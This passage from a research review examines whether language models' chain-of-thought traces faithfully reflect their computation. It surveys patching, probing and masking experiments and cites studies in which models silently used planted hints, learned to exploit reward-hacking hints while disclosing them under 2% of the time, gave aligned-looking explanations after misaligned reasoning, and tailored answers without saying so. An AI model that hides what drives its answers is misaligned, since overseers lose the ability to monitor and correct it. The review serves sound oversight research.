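and they set it to zero when the two falls together are too small to measure reliably. Falls of 0.9 and 0.3 give an index of 0.5.

The control is useful because almost any patch does some damage. But the tokens outside the trace include the question. If a model's answer depends on both the question and the trace, and each patch lowers the log-probability by 2, the index is zero. The index is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. Falls of 0.09 and 0.03 would also give 0.5, if they were large enough to count.

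The researchers tested 11 models on StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps. The index, averaged over layers, was 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for phi-4. Phi-4 is nearly four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The researchers think its index may be lower because it did not have the smaller model's specialised reasoning training, but one pair of models is weak evidence for that. The index was 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-4B. On average, 0.14% of Qwen3-8B's layers had a positive index, which works out to one layer on one of the 20 prompts.

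The Qwen models may have used their reasoning despite these low scores. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model can move the relevant information from the trace to other positions in early layers, after which patching the reasoning tokens has no effect. If a 36-layer model did this at layer 3, at most three layers could have a positive index, and the average could not exceed 0.083 even if the answer depended entirely on the trace. The index is more informative for comparing tasks within one model. On school mathematics problems, it tended to be higher when the problem needed longer intermediate calculations, which agrees with Jia and Mu's finding that models follow their text more closely on hard problems.

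*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches every token in the reasoning trace one by one, because a patch at a single position can miss the role of a longer passage. The results for individual tokens are noisy, so the method averages them by part of speech. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace.

### Patching and removing features

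Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched sparse-autoencoder features instead of whole vectors. They gave school mathematics problems to two models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, with and without three worked examples in the prompt. They selected the features that differed most between the two prompts and copied them from the run with examples into the run without examples. Patching two features was enough to raise the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 3 in the larger model with the sparser of two autoencoders. The same procedure usually lowered it in the smaller model.

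In the larger model, features chosen at random often worked better than the top-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread across many features. Part of the gain may also come from rebuilding the activation through the autoencoder, largely regardless of what the features represent. The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder for each prompt format, so features with the same number in the two autoencoders need not correspond.

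The experiment provides little evidence about text that a model writes for itself, because the reasoning was in the worked examples and the researchers patched only the last token of the prompt, at layer 2. They acknowledge that this does not trace effects through the reasoning process.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used one autoencoder for both conditions, which makes the features directly comparable. Five models answered each question twice, once directly and once after a trace. The researchers identified the features that were active at the answer position both times, then subtracted these shared features from the direct-answer run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

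Δp = P(answer, intact run) − P(answer, shared features removed)

Removing the shared features had nearly as much effect as removing the same number of the strongest features. Removing the same number of features active only in the direct answer had almost no effect, even when the researchers made the change to the vector the same size. In Qwen3-8B, on a logic benchmark, removing the shared features had 96% of the effect of removing every active feature.

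Similarity between the two sets of activations predicted these effects poorly. Among cases with above-median similarity, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected if similarity and Δp were unrelated. Similarity alone would therefore have provided very little evidence about causation.

Wang and colleagues treat a high Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning, but they removed the features from a run with no reasoning text, so a high Δp is not evidence that the text drives the answer. An answer-first model could score very highly, since the same early answer would produce the same features with or without a trace. To avoid confusing faithfulness with improved accuracy, the researchers also kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed, which excluded the cases in which writing the trace changed the answer. Removing the shared features from the run with a trace had a similarly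 large effect, so the model uses them there too, but they could have come from the text or from the question.

### Masking the preceding 30 tokens

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a path from earlier text to later activations. They divided traces from three models into eight kinds of operation, such as recalling a formula, deducing a conclusion and doing arithmetic, and trained probes to recognise each operation from the activations. They then reran the models on the same text, but stopped the first token of each operation from attending to the 30 tokens before it.

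The probe's score for the correct operation fell by an average of 0.44 in the probe's own units, and the drop was significant for five of the eight operations. Masking a random earlier block usually had a smaller effect, except for recall, perhaps because a formula can depend on something much further back.

Removing the nearest 30 tokens is a severe disturbance that might lower any probe's score. To check this, the researchers trained similar probes to recognise five kinds of passage in a Harry Potter novel, including questions and speculation. Masking did not lower those scores overall, but the literary probes had much less signal to lose, which weakens the comparison. Before masking, their AUC averaged 0.55 across layers, little better than guessing, compared with 0.94 for the reasoning probes.

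The study shows that a token's activations depend on information at the positions just before it. But the outcome it measures is the kind of step the model has begun, and any reader would also need the preceding words to recognise that. The researchers did not measure whether masking changed a calculated value or the final answer. A model's activations could represent the current step as arithmetic even if the model had already worked out the sum.

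### Information that the model does not use

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration that a probe can read information at a place where changing the activations has no effect. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the model's own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Most of their experiments compared three positions: the line break just after the answer, the token after that, and the colon just before the rating.

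Probes could predict the coming rating from the activations at all three positions. To steer the model, the researchers took the average activations on 25 high-confidence trials and subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence trials. Adding this difference at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the strongest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, while steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

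Patching gave the same pattern. The researchers replaced the answer's token vectors with averages, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original vector at the line break, at layer 25, brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the vector at the next token brought back effectively none (−1.4%). The researchers also moved line-break vectors between questions. A vector from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating on a high-confidence one, but a vector from another high-confidence trial did not.

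If an analyst recorded only the token after the line break, the reading would precede the rating and predict it. A Granger test uses this kind of evidence, which here would point to a position with no detectable influence on the rating. Early probing of language models had a similar weakness. According to Mueller and colleagues, probing studies in the late 2010s lacked consistent baselines and often did not check their claims causally, which probably encouraged researchers to turn to interventions.

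### States that ordinary runs never reach

Interventions on activations, like unnatural edits to the text, can put a model into a state that it would never reach by itself. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives an example from the researcher Neel Nanda in which the values of two neurons always lie on a circle. Replacing both values with their averages puts them at the centre, where they never are in practice. Patching in a vector from a real run avoids this problem, but the vector can still be abnormal in its new context, such as a vector for high confidence placed after an obviously wrong answer.

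Kumaran and colleagues compared their altered vectors with the natural variation over 3,000 trials and reported that all the changes stayed within it. Their own figures show an exception for the stronger steering, which lowered cosine similarity to the original vector to between 0.992 and 0.995, while about 95% of natural pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997. But the change was about as large at the token after the line break, where it had no effect on the rating. The effect at the line break therefore can't be explained by an unusual vector alone.

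Even if an intervention puts the model in an artificial state, an effect still shows that a connection exists. But it is much weaker evidence of how strong the connection is when the model reasons undisturbed.

### Backups, duplicates and broken chains

Interventions can also miss real causes. In GPT-2, certain attention heads copy the right name to the end of a sentence. When researchers disable these heads, other heads that normally contribute little copy the name instead. Removing one head at a time identifies the main heads but misses these backups, because removing a backup changes almost nothing while the main heads work. Mueller calls this preemption, a term from the philosophy of causation.

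A model may also have backups for its written reasoning, as Kang and colleagues' addition experiment suggested. If a patch kept the model from reading a written 5 and the model recomputed the number from the problem, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model never used the text.

The method is harder to apply when two causes act at the same time. Mueller uses the philosopher Ned Hall's example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so whether it breaks does not depend on either throw alone. Similarly, a trace that reads "B = 5, so A = 1 + 5" contains the 5 twice, and masking only one copy might leave the answer unchanged.

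Mueller proposes injecting activations as well as removing them, since injecting a cause can have a visible effect even when removing it does not. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that injection can also miss causes. Some GPT-2 heads, such as those that detect repeated names, matter only while other heads are active, so injecting their activations alone does almost nothing. Tests of single heads also do not predict the effect of intervening on a group. Replacing the activations of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small reduced its preference for the right name by 3.68, less than replacing those of only the 26 heads known to perform the task.

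Mueller argues that missing even a few of the many possible causes would bias the results, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. But Mueller also acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had shown fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model. The effects of most causes add together, so each cause should have at least a small measurable effect.

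Mueller's other objection is that dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes and effects. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a model may write a wrong number and then correct it. The correction depends on the mistake and the right answer depends on the correction, but the answer would also have been right without the mistake.

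Researchers therefore can't conclude that text affects an answer by combining one study in which the text affects an activation with another in which that activation affects the answer. The inference is valid if, for example, every path from the text to the answer runs through the activation and changes to the text can set the activation to any of its possible values. Mueller takes these conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, but considers them unlikely to hold for single neurons or heads, because many other components influence them and many paths go around them. It is safer to change the text and measure the answer in the same experiment, then use patches to find which activations carry the effect.

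### When an intervention has no effect

A positive Granger result is hard to interpret because a real influence and a hidden common cause can produce the same data. A null result from an intervention is also hard to interpret. The component may have no influence, or another component may compensate when it is changed. The information may also have moved elsewhere before the patch, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer, direction or strength.

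Two null results in the confidence study illustrate this. In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions separated the answer from the rating, and stopping the final colon from attending to the line break had no effect. But when the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the line break, the model's rating changed in 20% of trials. They also shortened the prompt, and then blocking only the colon's attention changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. In the longer prompt, the information had probably reached the colon through the instructions in between.

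The other null result came from Magistral Small, a reasoning model that wrote a trace before answering. Replacing the vector at the line break with an average affected its confidence ratings no more than the same replacement at the next token. But restoring that vector after the question and trace had been corrupted brought back much of the lost confidence, and swapping it between questions shifted the ratings. Probes detected the same information throughout the trace, most strongly at its end, so the model could apparently get it from there when the vector at the line break was replaced. Such redundancy may be common in long traces, which would make removal at a single position an especially weak test for them.

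Before trusting a null result, an experimenter should show that the method works where an effect must exist. Han and colleagues' steering failed this check at the point where the model writes its answer, so its failure elsewhere was uninformative. Kumaran and colleagues' steering passed a similar check, since the same kind of steering one token earlier changed the rating. The experimenter should also test both removing the activation and supplying it, and should block the routes from a step both one at a time and all at once. For a written number, blocking all routes means masking every copy of the number.

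The sample must also be large enough. Qwen3-4B had a CoT Mediation Index of zero on all 20 prompts. Even if 14% of such prompts had a positive index, a sample of 20 would contain none about 5% of the time.

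## Text that drives computation without describing it

Suppose every intervention on a trace succeeds, so that changing a written number changes the answer and patching shows which activations carry the effect. The text then influences the later computation, but the strongest of the three claims about the arithmetic trace, that the text's content is the reason for the answer, may still be false. The model might use the words in a way a reader would not expect, or it might use them as a reader would while something the text never mentions also shapes the answer.

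### Tokens as stored state

Levy and colleagues describe reasoning tokens as state, meaning stored information that a process needs in order to continue. Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each time it runs, the program reads the numbers so far and adds the next one by the rule

C_n = C_0 C_{n−1} + C_1 C_{n−2} + … + C_{n−1} C_0

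The program needs the earlier numbers to get 42, since 42 = 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. But few people would call the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42, because it doesn't contain the rule. Another program could write the same list by multiplying only the latest number:

C_n = C_{n−1} × 2(2n − 1) / (n + 1)

which gives 14 × 3 = 42. Changing the 14 alters what both programs write next, so an experimenter who checks only for a change learns that the text matters but not which rule the program follows. Changing the 5 to a 6 and keeping the 14 does separate them, because the adding program then writes 44 and the multiplying program still writes 42.

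The text can also drive the process while meaning something else to a reader. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. The program writes the list 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and works just as well as it would without the change. They suggest that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the phrase might encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

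Text can also affect computation in ways that depend even less on its meaning. A word such as "wait" might trigger a check of the previous step regardless of the rest of the sentence. Each extra token also gives the model a little more computation, and the amount does not depend on which token it is.

These examples show that text can drive computation without describing it. Levy and colleagues make the stronger, unqualified claim that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation, but the studies they cite found failures in particular settings. Those studies also leave open whether training on so much human writing biases models towards using words in their ordinary sense. The paraphrase and filler-dot tests by Lanham and colleagues are some evidence that it does, but a paraphrase that keeps the numbers would not detect the program that adds 10.

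### Features that respond to a few words

Triggers complicate measurements of how text affects "reasoning" activations. Several research groups have looked for sparse-autoencoder features that are more active on reasoning traces than on other text, and interpreted them as signs of reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to words alone. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning traces and other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature, typically three, into short passages of ordinary web text.

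Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were small. In the Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect, a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted each feature's strongest response, so some of the small effects may be due to chance.

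Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that had not responded. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detected and wrote ordinary text to activate it. It also reworded the reasoning passages that activated the feature most, keeping their meaning, to see whether the feature stopped activating. None of the 248 tracked reasoning reliably enough to pass. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". The test was strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The test covered only single features, and the researchers accept that a model may represent reasoning across many features.

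If an analyst used one of these features as the activation series, writing "wait" might well raise the feature's activation. An edit would confirm the effect, and a Granger test might also detect it. Both results would be correct, but they would show only that the model had processed the word.

### Causes that the text leaves out

The opposite failure occurs when the words mean what they appear to mean but omit something that influenced the answer. Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured an option, and another put the answer in fake metadata. When a model used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that described the answer as the product of unauthorized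 access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out for brevity. Training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems made it disclose hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. When Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, the models learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

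Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that the rate at which they acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rates also depended on the scoring method, with three automated classifiers giving overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found acknowledgments more often in the reasoning (about 87.5%) than in the answer text (about 28.6%). *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) similarly found that models can act on misaligned reasoning and then give explanations that look aligned. An overseer therefore probably learns more from the trace than from the model's later account of it.

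Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes a trace incomplete, which they distinguish from unfaithful. They generated one trace with the hint in the prompt (c_h) and one without it (c), then showed the model each trace after the plain question, x. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect that passes through the trace is

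p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

If swapping only the trace raises p from 0.10 to 0.40, the trace's effect is 0.30. With the professor hint, this effect differed significantly from zero in all three small models and on all three datasets, even though the researchers had tried to select traces that did not mention the hint. The language model they used to detect mentions had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the selected traces may have mentioned the hint.

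Their result counts against the idea that such traces are only rationalisations. It is also a clear example of text that helps cause an answer without showing why the model gave it. Whether to call such text unfaithful depends on the definition, but it fails the completeness condition that Barez and colleagues set.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a model may mention the hint given enough attempts. In Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But an overseer usually has only one trace. If each trace had the same independent chance of mentioning the professor, a 13% chance would produce roughly that figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

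### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for omitted causes without planting hints. They asked 15 frontier models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. A model that gives the same answer to both questions contradicts itself.

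When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no 198 times out of 200. In one trace, it reasoned correctly that the two places are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it still said no 126 times out of 200, and in one trace it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

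Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across similar questions, and the less accurate answer went in the direction of that lean. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

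Claude's 0.04% is consistent with its 25% in the hint experiments. The 25% is a share of the answers that a hint had influenced, while the 0.04% is a share of all pairs, most of which may have involved no bias. A model could have few biases on these questions and still rarely disclose them.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. The trace might then faithfully describe reasoning from different facts. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the trace began. Models also sometimes gave different release dates for the same film, each supporting the answer given, although differences in recall could also explain this.

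### When the model needs the trace

An overseer may not need a complete explanation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls consistent faithfulness a very high bar that most safety analyses might not require in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It treats the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning. On this view, it could be enough that the model's computation depends causally on the trace. Korbak and colleagues argue that long tasks create this dependence by making models do some of their planning in the trace. Relying on this dependence is reasonable for a long plan in ordinary language, but less so for a bias that needs no steps of its own.

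Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested such a case. They gave Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of naming the right condition without a trace, so it could not have been rationalising an answer that it already had. Then they removed one fact from the record and sampled new traces. The smallest share of correct answers that the fact could have influenced is

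(accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the fact

In the experiment, accuracy was 19% lower without the patient's sex in the record and 24% lower without a field labelled "query on thyroxine". These are relative drops, so a fall from 50% to 40% would count as 20%. The traces almost never presented either one as a factor in the diagnosis.

The researchers also tested whether these facts could affect the answer without going through the written reasoning. They took traces written without the fact, found the point where the answer had settled, and added the fact to the prompt while keeping the trace and its activations fixed. Adding the fact this way produced about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore passes through the trace, in its words or in the activations at their positions. The model needed the trace, but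 someone reading it would have missed this influence.

This is strong evidence that causal dependence is not sufficient, at least for detecting bias. The tests covered only harmless tasks and models with up to 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become more reliable when a model must spend many consecutive steps on the factor itself. If so, METR's view would still hold for long plans.

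Omissions also occur in much larger recent models. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They supplied information about a user's preferences, such as political leaning, and checked whether the trace included a decision to tailor the answer. For every model, this decision appeared less often when the information came from a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. The decision also appeared less often for every model when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails.

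Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the tool and the user's message by at most 7 points. Some of the unrecorded cases may not be omissions, because an answer can match a preference by coincidence. The result still matters for AI agents, which get much of their information through tools.

### Testing content as well as influence

A test of content has to predict how the answer should change, as well as whether it changes. The main possibilities respond differently to three kinds of edit:

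| How the model uses the text | Reword it, same meaning | Change only the meaning | Replace it with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a reader would | Same answer | The answer that the new meaning implies | Answer may change |
| As a private code | Answer may change | Change need not fit the new meaning | Answer may change |
| As a trigger | Same answer if the trigger survives | Same answer if the trigger survives | Answer may change |
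| As computing time | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |

In the arithmetic trace, an experimenter could replace "B = 5" with "B is five" and expect the answer to stay at 6. Changing the 5 to a 7 should give 8, and any other new answer would suggest that the model was not using the number as written. To test the stated method, the experimenter could change "A = 1 + B" to "A = 2 + B" in both the problem and the trace, which should give 7. Changing it only in the trace would make the trace contradict the problem, and the model might respond to the contradiction rather than the changed method. Paraphrases also need to keep any expressions of doubt, since dropping them changes the meaning.

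Editing the trace cannot rule out an unstated cause, because the cause may lie in the prompt or in a habit the model learned in training. The experimenter therefore also has to vary facts that the trace does not mention, as Bürger and colleagues did, or reverse the question, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Swapping traces between prompts then shows whether the influence passes through the text. These checks cover only the causes the experimenter thought to vary.

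The experimenter should also remove the factors that the trace does mention. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on their measure by listing every fact in the record as an influence, even those that made no difference.
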